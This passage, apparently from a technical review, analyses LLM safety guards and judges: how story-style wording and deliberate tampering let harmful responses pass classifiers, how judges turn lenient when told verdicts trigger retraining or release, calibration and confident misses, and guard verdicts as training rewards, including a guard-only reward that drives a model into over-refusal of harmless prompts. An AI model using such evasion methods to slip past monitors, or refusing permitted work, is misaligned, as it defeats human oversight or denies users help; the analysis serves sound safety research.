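There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one counts for 2 percentage points. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, which could be partly chance, while the HarmBench classifier's rose from six to eighteen.

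The three guards that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones, so their overall accuracy reflected only part of the change. WildGuard's accuracy fell by only 2 points, from 93% to 91%.

Deliberate tampering had a larger effect. Eiras and colleagues altered the responses to mislead the judge while leaving the harmful content in place, and WildGuard missed all 50 harmful responses in two of the three tests. They also tested one LLM judge, Selene Mini, on tampered responses, though not on the three styles. The simplest kind of tampering raised its miss rate from 6% to 90% but had almost no effect on the four specialised systems.

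*Judge Reliability Harness* tested four LLM judges on four benchmarks and found that changes in formatting, wording or length could cause errors. None was reliable in every setting.

Neither *Know Thy Judge* nor *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Qwen3Guard. Base models wrote many of the harmful responses in its training data, so it would be useful to test it on stories and polished chatbot prose. The method of Eiras and colleagues would suit this well, because a change in the guard's verdict would probably be due to style.

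### How the wording of the judge's instructions changes the result

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found that cosmetic rewording of the rules can change a judge's verdicts. Such rewording can also change a model's safety score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions for one LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. Some told the judge to examine each claim separately, and others asked for an overall verdict. Half gave the judge the role of an expert. The judge then assessed six models' responses to all 400 HarmBench requests.

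For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Most of this difference came from small changes in wording, since instructions with the same structure and role still produced shares up to 20.1 points apart.

Copyright requests account for much of the effect. Their harmful share varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. People might also disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song counts as harmful. The result therefore reflects unclear rules on copyright more than how well the judge recognises dangerous instructions.

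Large differences between models remained after the rewording. DeepSeek V3 had the highest share of outputs judged harmful under all 12 sets of instructions, but the order of models with closer scores, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed with the wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording gives the most accurate verdicts.

It also doesn't show how guards would react. Qwen3Guard comes with a fixed instruction, so two groups that use it as intended will give it the same instruction. The wording can vary more with a guard that reads the developer's own safety policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

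### Telling a judge what its verdict will lead to

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether LLM judges become more lenient when their instructions state the consequences of their verdicts. They gave three judges 1,520 fixed responses and varied one part of the instructions. One version stated that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained, another that low scores would lead to its withdrawal, and a third that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. A neutral version mentioned no consequences.

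The largest change Gupta and colleagues highlight came from a DeepSeek reasoning model judging subtly harmful responses to HarmBench requests. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral instructions and 23.3% when high scores would lead to release. They had predicted an increase, since a wider release would seem to call for more caution.

The average effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two safety benchmarks, depending on the judge and the stated consequence, but averaging the individual results in their appendix gives drops of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, 46 show more lenient verdicts, 16 show stricter ones and 10 show no change. The judges do seem to tend towards leniency, but less consistently than Gupta and colleagues suggest.

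A more lenient judge can be more accurate on safe responses. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges, wrongly flagged 10.0% of the clearly safe responses to HarmBench requests under the neutral instructions and 7.3% under each of the other three versions of the instructions.

Gupta and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek model's written reasoning for any sign that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning wouldn't reveal the bias. They may be right, but the search may also have failed, because its terms included "production" and "consequence", which one would expect to appear at least occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

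They didn't test specialised safety classifiers, so it is unknown whether guards have the same bias. Qwen3Guard's standard instruction doesn't mention consequences, and the developer supplies only the conversation. But the conversation could mention consequences, for example if a chatbot wrote that it would be shut down for giving an unsafe answer. Researchers could test this by adding such a sentence to responses with known labels and counting how many verdicts changed.

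## Confidence scores and the errors guards share

A guard can give an obvious case and a close one the same label, but it assigns that label different probabilities. Developers use these probabilities to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a second judge. This can catch errors only among the low-confidence verdicts, and guards sometimes label a harmful response safe with high confidence.

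### Reading a probability from a label

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. To get a probability from a guard, a developer takes the logits of the label words at the point where the verdict appears and ignores the rest. For a guard with two labels,

p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

where u and s are the logits for "unsafe" and "safe". If u is 5 and s is 3, the probability is 88%. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same result, because only the difference counts. The guard's confidence is the probability of the label it chose, which is the larger of p and 1 − p.

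The label words vary between guards. WildGuard outputs "yes" or "no" after the words "Harmful response:", so its probability of harm comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Qwen3Guard has three labels, so a developer who wants a single probability of harm has to choose strict or loose mode first.

Guards that reason before they answer may give less useful probabilities. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were zero or one, probably because the written reasoning settled the answer before the guard produced the label. Developers therefore have almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

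### Calibration and how to measure it

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A well-calibrated guard can still be inaccurate: one that was right 70% of the time and always 70% confident would be perfectly calibrated but a poor filter.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

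ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. The table shows 100 invented verdicts.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.80 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.98 | 63 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.10 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.076. This guard is overconfident, with an average confidence of about 91% and an accuracy of 83%. Most of its ECE comes from the top bin, which contains the predictions a developer would be least inclined to check.

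### How well calibrated guards are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured nine guards and specialised classifiers on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 on prompts, by WildGuard, and 0.114 on responses, by MD-Judge. On WildGuard's own test prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

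Calibration was often worse on jailbreaks. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 on a set of jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 0.349. Overconfidence can't explain most of that error, because it can't add more to the ECE than the share of verdicts that are wrong. An F1 of 92.8 allows at most about 13% wrong verdicts, so WildGuard must often have given correct verdicts with too little confidence. A system that refers uncertain verdicts would spend more money on referrals as a result, but it wouldn't be less safe.

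Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. WildGuard's ECE was 0.092 on Qwen's responses to jailbreaks and 0.373 on those from Koala, an older chatbot. A threshold chosen on one chatbot's responses may therefore work badly on another's.

Another experiment suggests that a guard's confidence about a response partly reflects the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave these blanks an average 63% probability of being safe after harmless prompts, but 16% after harmful ones.

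A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T before calculating the probability. With T = 2, a logit difference of 4 becomes 2 and the confidence falls from 98% to 88%, but the label stays the same. Liu and colleagues chose T for each guard on one dataset and applied it to the others. This lowered Llama Guard 3's average ECE on responses from 0.240 to 0.220 but raised MD-Judge's from 0.114 to 0.145. Temperature scaling keeps a two-label guard's verdicts in the same order of confidence, so a developer who refers the least confident fifth will refer the same responses with or without the correction.

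More recent figures are lower. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.049 for Llama Guard 3, 0.056 for WildGuard and 0.014 for Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, on human-labelled responses from WildGuard's test set. Jev takes any question with a fixed set of answers, so it isn't strictly a guard. It returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. Lee and colleagues asked it whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm.

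Liu and colleagues had earlier measured the same two guards on responses from the same test set and found 0.111 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.159 for WildGuard. The guards hadn't changed, so the difference must come from how the two groups ran the test, perhaps from the instructions they gave the guards or the way they formed the bins.

ECE also depends on the test set. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports an ECE of about 0.23 for Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, another set of responses, even after extra training meant to make its verdicts more robust. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard averages 0.138 over several test sets and LLaDA-Guard averages 0.088. Jev's 0.014 comes from a single set, so it isn't directly comparable with either average.

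### Accepting confident verdicts and referring the rest

Systems usually apply a threshold to a guard's confidence. They accept the guard's verdict if its confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise send the response to a stronger, more expensive judge, whose verdict is final.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Jev as the first judge and OpenAI's GPT-6 as the second, mostly on tasks other than safety. On 1,610 pairs of answers, with a threshold fixed in advance, Jev referred 31% of the pairs to GPT-6. The combination chose the better answer 0.9 points more often than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. It worked because Jev made most of its errors when its confidence was low. Across three sets of tasks, the two judges were almost equally accurate when Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 (94.7% for Jev and 94.4% for GPT-6). Below that, Jev was right 67.7%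 of the time and GPT-6 75.0%.

The savings were smaller on two new sets of difficult questions, where the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but referred 74% of the pairs and so saved only a quarter of the cost. Jev's confidence was also less reliable when style was misleading. At a confidence of 0.9 or more, its error rate was 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was.

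Li and colleagues chose the threshold on those two sets by a stricter rule, using 100 labelled examples from each. The rule requires the low end of the estimated range for accuracy to be good enough, while a simpler rule would require this only of the estimate itself. They estimate that for a combined set of tasks, the stricter rule cuts the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%.

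### What confidence doesn't catch

Referral can't correct a confident miss, which is a harmful response that the guard labels safe with enough confidence that it isn't sent to the second judge. Lee and colleagues counted confident misses for Jev. They used 100 labelled responses to find the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate. They then applied that threshold, 0.93, to 1,609 other responses, of which 267 were harmful.

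Jev referred 19.4% of the responses. It confidently passed 30 of the harmful responses, or 11.2%, and raised no confident false alarms. This is compatible with its low ECE, because ECE averages over all verdicts and can hide errors concentrated in a small group, such as the harmful responses here. The 30 errors were only 2.3% of the roughly 1,300 verdicts Jev did not refer, so a confidence of around 98% in those verdicts would be about right.

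To compare the guards fairly, Lee and colleagues also referred the least confident 19.4% of verdicts from Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, then repeated the comparison at 30%. The table shows how many of the 267 harmful responses each guard confidently passed.

| Share referred | Jev | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4% | 30 (11.2%) | 29 (10.9%) | 33 (12.4%) |
| 30% | 15 (5.6%) | 20 (7.5%) | 26 (9.7%) |

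At the lower referral rate, the results for Jev, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are too close to separate, even though Jev's ECE is less than a third of either guard's. Llama Guard 3 also raised four confident false alarms and WildGuard raised one. Jev does better at a 30% referral rate, so its confidence scores seem more useful for finding errors when the second judge can review more responses.

Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 cut its confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, or about five, but meant referring 63% of all responses to the second judge. Increasing the share referred from 19.4% to 30% takes about 170 more referrals and removes 15 confident misses, or about 11 referrals per miss removed. Increasing it from 30% to 63% takes about 530 more referrals and removes ten, or about 53 per miss. The extra referrals help only if the second judge recognises the harm.

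All of Jev's confident errors were "safe" verdicts, so a developer could require more confidence for "safe" than for "unsafe". That would probably avoid only a few referrals, because most responses are harmless and most verdicts are therefore "safe".

To test whether reassuring words could mislead Jev, Lee and colleagues also added an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to harmful responses. In 801 trials, this changed at most 1.7% of Jev's "harmful" verdicts and none of the confident ones. Updating Jev also made little difference: the new version had 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms. Rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents, so repeating the check after each update is cheap. But choosing a new threshold each time may be unwise, because one or two of the 100 labelled responses would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 under the same rule.

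### Why a second guard helps less than expected

Another option is to ask a second guard to check the first one's confident passes. If the two made unrelated errors, this would work very well. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 of the 267 harmful responses, so by chance it should miss about the same share of Jev's 30:

30 × 29/267 = 3.3

It actually missed 15. For WildGuard, the same calculation gives 30 × 33/267 = 3.7, and it missed 16.

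If a developer accepts a response as safe only when Jev and Llama Guard 3 both confidently classify it as safe, 15 harmful responses get through, or 5.6% of the harmful ones. About three would get through if the two guards' errors were unrelated. Fifteen is half as many as with Jev alone, but Jev alone also gets down to 15 if it refers 30% of responses, and requiring two confident classifications would increase referrals too. Adding the second guard may therefore achieve little more than using a stricter threshold for Jev.

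A stronger judge can also repeat confident errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with three LLM judges at grading text, such as essays and chatbot replies, against written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer on similar items, so a shared habit of harsh grading doesn't explain the whole overlap. For more expensive models from the same three companies, the rate was 94.8%. These tasks weren't about safety, and the sample covers only the most confident errors, so the percentages may not apply to guards.

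The simplest explanation for guards missing the same responses is that some harmful responses are harder to recognise than others. The figure of 3.3 assumes that Llama Guard 3 is equally likely to miss any harmful response. Suppose instead that 60 of the 267 are hard, and that each of two guards independently misses a random half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each guard would miss 30, and they would share 60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15, which is close to the real result. The overlap alone therefore can't show that guards learned their errors from a common source.

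Some evidence suggests that borderline content contributes to these errors. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those items. Lee and colleagues' two annotators also often disagreed in a separate audit of responses that Jev had passed. But LLM judges repeated some of Jev's errors on items where the raters were unanimous, so ambiguity isn't the whole explanation.

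Some shared errors may also be mistakes in the test labels. In the study by Li and colleagues, Jev was completely confident in 2,332 verdicts, and on all but two of them, Jev and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong. About 50 of these verdicts counted as errors. When people rechecked a sample of answers from one of the test sets, they found that the evidence didn't support the labels on 24 of the 26 answers that both judges had supposedly got wrong. WildGuard's test set may have fewer wrong labels, but any it has would also inflate the overlap in errors.

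Similar training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but this is conjecture for Jev and the two guards because TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, whose training code uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples. A closely related OpenAI model was one of the LLM judges in the comparison, so the Decider could have learned mistakes from its labels that the judge also makes. Qwen3Guard carries the same risk because its training labels came mostly from other Qwen models.

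Similar base models are another possible cause, also unproven here. They can't be the only cause if the guards start from different models. Rao and Callison-Burch concluded that their data couldn't separate the possible causes. Having several people relabel the responses that two guards both missed could help. If the overlap remained among responses that all the labelers considered clearly harmful, shared training would become a more likely explanation.

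Confident misses are also hard to notice in use. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, showed a similar problem in mathematics, where a small model answered questions and a second model, the checker, decided which answers to accept. About 3% of the delivered answers were wrong by the checker's estimate, but between 14% and 32% were wrong according to an answer key that the checker did not have. On harder problems, a stronger checker accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

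The messages a guard screens rarely come with correct labels, so people have to check a sample of the ones it confidently passes. A random sample of ordinary traffic would contain very few misses. If 1% of 100,000 messages are harmful and the guard confidently passes 11.2% of those, there are 112 confident misses, and someone who read 1,000 confident passes would find one or two. Sampling responses to prompts already known to be harmful would find more.

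## Using a guard's verdict as a training reward

Developers who train a model on a guard's verdicts often call the guard a verifier. The word comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A guard fits into the same software because it also reads a finished response and returns a verdict that a program can turn into a number. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) even treats safety as "an objectively verifiable property" of a model's answer.

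Unlike a reward for solving mathematics problems, a guard's verdict isn't checked against a known answer. The mathematics problem was solved before training began, so a program can compare the model's answer with the solution. The guard judges a new response that nobody has established to be harmful or harmless. It predicts the label that an annotator would have given the response, and in Qwen3Guard's case the annotator is usually another Qwen model. If the prediction is wrong, nothing else in the training process corrects it.

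Guards and mathematics checkers also make different kinds of errors. A mathematics checker might reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", which a developer can fix with a few lines of code. It also accepts answers that a model reached by bad reasoning, which Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) calls "lucky guesses", but these answers are still correct. A guard can pass a harmful response, perhaps only because it is written as a story. In work on safety training, "verifiable" often means little more than that a program can produce the verdict.

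### Two rewards for one model

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives two reward formulas that the Qwen team used to train Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot that can answer directly or write out its thinking first. Both formulas use safety verdicts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The trained model is called Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

Write x for the prompt, t for the thinking text and y for the final answer. The guard-only reward is

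r = 1 if the guard labels both t and y Safe, and 0 otherwise

Controversial earns 0 here, as in strict mode. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score, h, from the reward model WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

r = min(−10, h) if t or y is unsafe

r = min(−5, h) if y is a refusal

r = h otherwise

The first condition that applies decides the reward, so a refusal that follows unsafe thinking counts as unsafe. Taking the minimum caps the reward at −10 for an unsafe response and −5 for a refusal, however high the helpfulness score.

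Suppose a user claims to be writing a crime novel and asks how the burglar would get into a locked flat. The table shows scores for four possible responses. The responses and their helpfulness scores are invented, and the thinking text is safe in all four.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: working instructions for opening the lock | 4 | 0 | −10 |
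| Refusing: "Sorry, I can't help with that" | −3 | 1 | −5 |
| Evasive: "There are many ways in, depending on your story" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Helpful and safe: a tense scene that leaves out the method | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The Qwen team trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which weights each response by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Under the guard-only reward, the four responses average 0.75, so the refusal, the evasive answer and the scene each get +0.25, and training doesn't favor the scene over the other two. Under the hybrid reward, the average is −2.75, so the scene gets +7.75, the evasive answer +1.75, the refusal −2.25 and the instructions −7.25, before the algorithm rescales them.

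The hybrid reward can still encourage refusals, because training uses only the difference between each response's reward and the group average. If seven of eight responses were harmful and the eighth was a refusal, the average would be about −9.4 and the refusal would score 4.4 above it. The model therefore learns to refuse when it has found nothing better, and the penalty starts to discourage refusals once safe answers appear in the same group.

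The hybrid formula uses a test called is_unsafe, but the Qwen team defines only is_safe, which is true only for the label Safe. A Controversial response gets −10 or less if is_unsafe is the opposite of is_safe, but keeps its full helpfulness score if is_unsafe covers only the label Unsafe. The first, stricter reading is more likely, because the team defines is_safe strictly just before the formula and mentions it again right after. If the guard labelled the burglary scene Controversial, someone reproducing the method would give it a reward of −10 on the first reading and 5 on the second.

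### The training prompts

All the training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. The Qwen team had the untrained Qwen3-4B answer each prompt eight times, with and without thinking. They then dropped every prompt whose eight responses were all safe or all unsafe. This left about 13,700 prompts for the thinking mode and 6,700 for the non-thinking mode.

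The team dropped the uniform groups because the model would have learned nothing from them under the guard-only reward. If all eight responses get the same reward, each reward equals the average and the adjustments are all zero. If the model responds harmfully to a prompt half the time, the filter has a 99% chance of keeping that prompt. If the model responds harmfully 95% of the time, the chance is only 34%, so the filter also removes many of the prompts on which the model most needs to improve.

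The argument for dropping them is weaker under the hybrid reward. Eight unsafe responses would nearly all get −10, but eight safe ones could include refusals, evasions and useful answers, and the model would have learned from the differences between their rewards.

Because the training set contained no harmless prompts, the refusal penalty applied only to refusals of harmful requests, where refusing is often reasonable. The hybrid reward therefore trains the model to find a safe and useful response to a harmful request, as in the burglary scene. When no such response exists, the formula rewards an evasive answer more than a plain refusal.

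### What the two rewards produced

The Qwen team tested the models on 2,210 other prompts from WildJailbreak and used WildGuard to label both safety and refusals. The table gives the results in non-thinking mode. The last four rows are tests of general ability.

| | Before training | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
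| Arena-Hard v2 (open-ended requests, win rate) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 |

After training, WildGuard classified all of the guard-only model's responses as safe, but the model was almost useless on these prompts. The hybrid model kept nearly all of the safety gain and refused less often than before training, though a large Qwen model used as a second judge scored its safety at only 86.5%. The team's streaming method, CARE, had come close to the hybrid model's results without any training, but it needs a guard running alongside the chatbot.

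Neither reward changed scores on the general tests much. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a drop of 0.9 points is less than a third of one problem. The guard-only model still solved mathematics problems about as well as before, so it had not learned to refuse everything. It refused mainly when a prompt resembled its training prompts.

The refusal figures are harder to interpret because each one pools 2,000 harmful prompts with 210 harmless ones. The guard-only model's 96.6% refusal rate amounts to about 2,135 refusals. Even if it refused all 2,000 harmful prompts, it must also have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones (64%), which is severe over-refusal.

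For the hybrid model, 5.3% is about 117 refusals. The model could have refused only harmful prompts or only harmless ones, so its refusal rate on harmless prompts could be anything from 0 to 56%. The Qwen team concludes that the hybrid reward avoids over-refusal. That may well be true, but the pooled figure mostly reflects how rarely the model refuses harmful requests. A separate refusal rate for the 210 harmless prompts would have shown whether the model over-refuses.

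### Why a guard-only reward leads to refusal

The model gave up on useful answers almost entirely because refusals earn the guard-only reward more reliably, even though a safe and useful answer also earns it in full. Suppose the guard passes every refusal but only 80% of attempts at a useful answer, because some attempts contain harmful details and others raise false alarms. If the model refuses half the time, the average reward is 0.9. Refusals are then 0.1 above that average and attempts are, on average, 0.1 below it, so training makes refusals more common. When the model refuses 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.98, and attempts fall 0.18 below it. Training continues to favor refusals until there are no attempts left to compare them with.

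A more accurate guard would slow the model's shift toward refusal but wouldn't reverse it, because the guard-only reward favours refusing as long as an attempt carries any more risk than a refusal.

The hybrid reward changes the balance of risks. Take the values from the burglary example, and suppose the guard flags a share q of the model's attempts at a useful answer. An attempt then earns, on average,

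5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q

With these numbers, the model does best by attempting a useful answer when the guard flags fewer than 40% of attempts, and by being evasive when it flags more. Refusing is never the best choice because its reward of −5 is always lower than the −1 for an evasive answer, though it does beat attempting a useful answer when the guard flags more than two thirds of attempts. The real thresholds depend on the helpfulness scores, but any such reward puts a finite penalty on unsafe responses, so a response with some risk of being unsafe can still have the highest expected reward if its helpfulness score is high enough.

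The refusal penalty and the helpfulness model serve different purposes. With the penalty alone, evasive answers would earn the same reward as useful ones, and a model could learn to decline in words that the guard doesn't recognise as a refusal. Qwen3Guard also labels too many responses as refusals, so in training the penalty would have removed the helpfulness reward from each mislabelled response.

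A helpfulness model can score a useful answer above an evasive one. It might be enough without the penalty, unless it also gives polite refusals high scores, which is quite possible for a model trained on people's preferences. The Qwen team introduced both together and didn't test either alone, so their results don't show which one prevented the collapse.

### Labelling the prompts instead

AlphaAlign takes a different approach. Instead of asking a guard about each response, Zhang and colleagues label each prompt in advance as harmful or harmless, then reward the model for refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest:

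harmful prompt: reward = f × format + a × refusal

harmless prompt: reward = f × format − a × refusal + helpfulness

Format is 1 if the model writes its safety reasoning and its answer in the required structure. Refusal is 1 if the answer matches one of a list of stock phrases, such as "Sorry, I can't comply", that the instructions tell the model to use. The weights f and a set how much each counts. Helpfulness is how far an answer's reward-model score is above the average for its group, or zero for refusals and below-average answers.

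Searching a response for a fixed refusal phrase is closer to checking a mathematical answer than relying on a guard's verdict is, because the search leaves little room for error. But it only verifies that the model refused, and the reward depends entirely on the prompt's label to establish whether refusal was correct. A wrong label therefore rewards the wrong behaviour every time the prompt comes up.

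In the burglary example, if the prompt's label is harmful and both weights are 1, the refusal earns 2 and the other three responses earn 1 each, assuming they all follow the format. The working instructions therefore earn as much as the scene that leaves them out. AlphaAlign gives its highest reward to the response that Qwen's hybrid reward penalises, and refusing is the only way it can teach a model to handle a harmful request.

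The reward prevents a collapse into refusal quite directly, since refusing harmless prompts loses points. Zhang and colleagues also trained a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, without the helpfulness reward, and its over-refusal still fell during training. The labels alone seem to have been enough to prevent collapse, though the helpfulness reward helped preserve general ability in another test.

The full method needed fewer than 200 training steps. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks in WildGuard's test set from 31.6% to 6.4%, as measured by the refusal search followed by Llama Guard 3. The model also answered slightly more harmless prompts correctly, raising its score on CoCoNot, a test of over-refusal, from 88.9% to 91.3%.

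These are good results for such a simple reward, but two of the three models still show a trade-off between safety and usefulness, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that this breaks it. On the 7-billion-parameter version, jailbreak success fell from 27.1% to 0.3%, but the CoCoNot score also fell, from 96.3% to 93.1%. Both Qwen models improved on school mathematics, while Llama 3.2 lost 8.3 points.

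### A verifier built for training

Shanghai AI Lab trained a separate verifier that judges both the response and whether a refusal was needed. It uses six labels: safe with refusal, safe with warning, safe without risk, unsafe, unnecessary refusal, and illogical completion. "I can't help with that" can therefore be labelled safe with refusal after one prompt and unnecessary refusal after another. A reward based on these labels could penalise refusals only when they are unnecessary, whereas Qwen's hybrid formula penalises all refusals.

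A developer could get something similar from Qwen3Guard by combining its verdict on the prompt with its refusal line, counting a refusal as unnecessary when the guard labels the prompt Safe. The prompt verdicts would be the weak point, because guards and test sets disagree most on them.

The lab built its verifier on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both text and images. It generated questions in 10 broad categories of risk and 400 narrower ones, had Gemini 2.0 and InternVL2.5-78B answer them, and had people label the answers, which produced 45,000 examples. To counter over-refusal, the lab added 20,000 ordinary harmless questions, with both helpful answers and refusals, so that the verifier would see many clearly unnecessary refusals.

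The resulting verifier is good but not the best on every test. On WildGuard's test set, it has an F1 of 81.2, just above the 80.0 of InternVL2.5-78B, a general-purpose model about ten times its size. On the lab's own test, it leads GPT-4.1 by 79.2 to 69.3, though this lead is less surprising because the lab also wrote the verifier's training labels. On SIUO, a public test with images, its accuracy is 88.6%, compared with 98.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

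The lab combined the verifier's score with other rewards when it trained SafeWork-R1, which is itself based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

total = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task

The task part covers safety, values, factual accuracy and instruction following. The lab kept the four weights on similar scales so that no single part would dominate. The formula does not specify the value of each of the six safety labels.

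The lab first trained the model's general ability, then trained safety, values and general ability together, because safety tended to decline when difficult reasoning tasks came afterwards. Mixing in general tasks probably also discourages refusal, since a model that refuses a mathematics problem gets no credit for the answer. *SafeWork-R1* reports an average improvement of 46.54% over the original model on safety tests and 13.45% on general ones. Those figures cover the whole training process, including imitation of worked reasoning and several rounds of reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the verifier's contribution.

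### Practising recovery from unsafe reasoning

A guard can also help in training by locating unsafe text rather than scoring it. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) used the streaming version of Qwen3Guard to find the point where a model's reasoning turned unsafe, then trained the model to recover from there.

The method works in four steps:

1. The trained model answers a prompt, writing out its reasoning first.
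2. The streaming guard labels every token of the reasoning. If two tokens in a row are Controversial or Unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning off at the first flagged token and stores it with the prompt.
3. In a later round, the model receives the prompt and the stored reasoning, and has to continue from that point.
4. The generative Qwen3Guard judges the final answer, which determines the reward.

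A safe answer earns a reward of 1 unless it refuses a harmless prompt. All other answers earn 0. The reward uses both prompt labels and a guard, and half of the 3,000 training prompts were harmless, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything. The store holds only the 256 most recent examples, so that the model practises on mistakes it still makes.

Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same reward and prompts but no stored reasoning. On jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, Llama Guard 3 judged 56.0% of Qwen3-8B's responses safe before training, 82.8% after ordinary training and 95.1% after Self-ReSET. The ordinary version went through the data twice as many times, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. Compliance with harmless prompts on XSTest fell slightly, from 98.8% to 96.4%.

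The gain was smaller on attacks that disguise harmful reasoning as a series of harmless steps. On these attacks, two other models trained with Self-ReSET gave safe responses only 23.5% and 37% of the time, up from zero.

The streaming guard was not very accurate at finding unsafe reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 2,935 pieces of unfinished reasoning, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. It missed 904 unsafe pieces and raised 104 false alarms, and its precision was 94.2%. These figures imply that only about 340 pieces were safe, so the guard flagged about 30% of the safe pieces and missed about 35% of the unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues take the precision as evidence that the guard "rarely produces false alarms", but the precision was high mainly because nearly nine in ten pieces were unsafe.

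These errors do less damage here than they would in a reward, because neither directly rewards the wrong answer. If the guard misses some unsafe reasoning, the model loses one training opportunity. If it raises a false alarm, the model trains from a harmless starting point. The other guard's verdict on the final answer can still reward the wrong answer.

### Whether to grade the reasoning

Qwen's two rewards grade the thinking text as well as the answer. Suppose the model works out in its thinking how the burglar would open the lock, then refuses to tell the user. The guard-only reward gives this 0. The hybrid reward gives it −10 or less, the same as if the model had given the user the instructions.

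The practical reason to grade the thinking text is that people can read it. Qwen3-4B is an open model, so anyone who runs it sees this text, and instructions for a crime are as usable there as in the answer. *SafeWork-R1* notes that reasoning models often write sensitive material on the way to a safe answer, so grading only the answer would leave that material in place. Shanghai AI Lab addressed this partly by rewarding shorter reasoning on general tasks, on the theory that a model that writes less has fewer chances to write something harmful.

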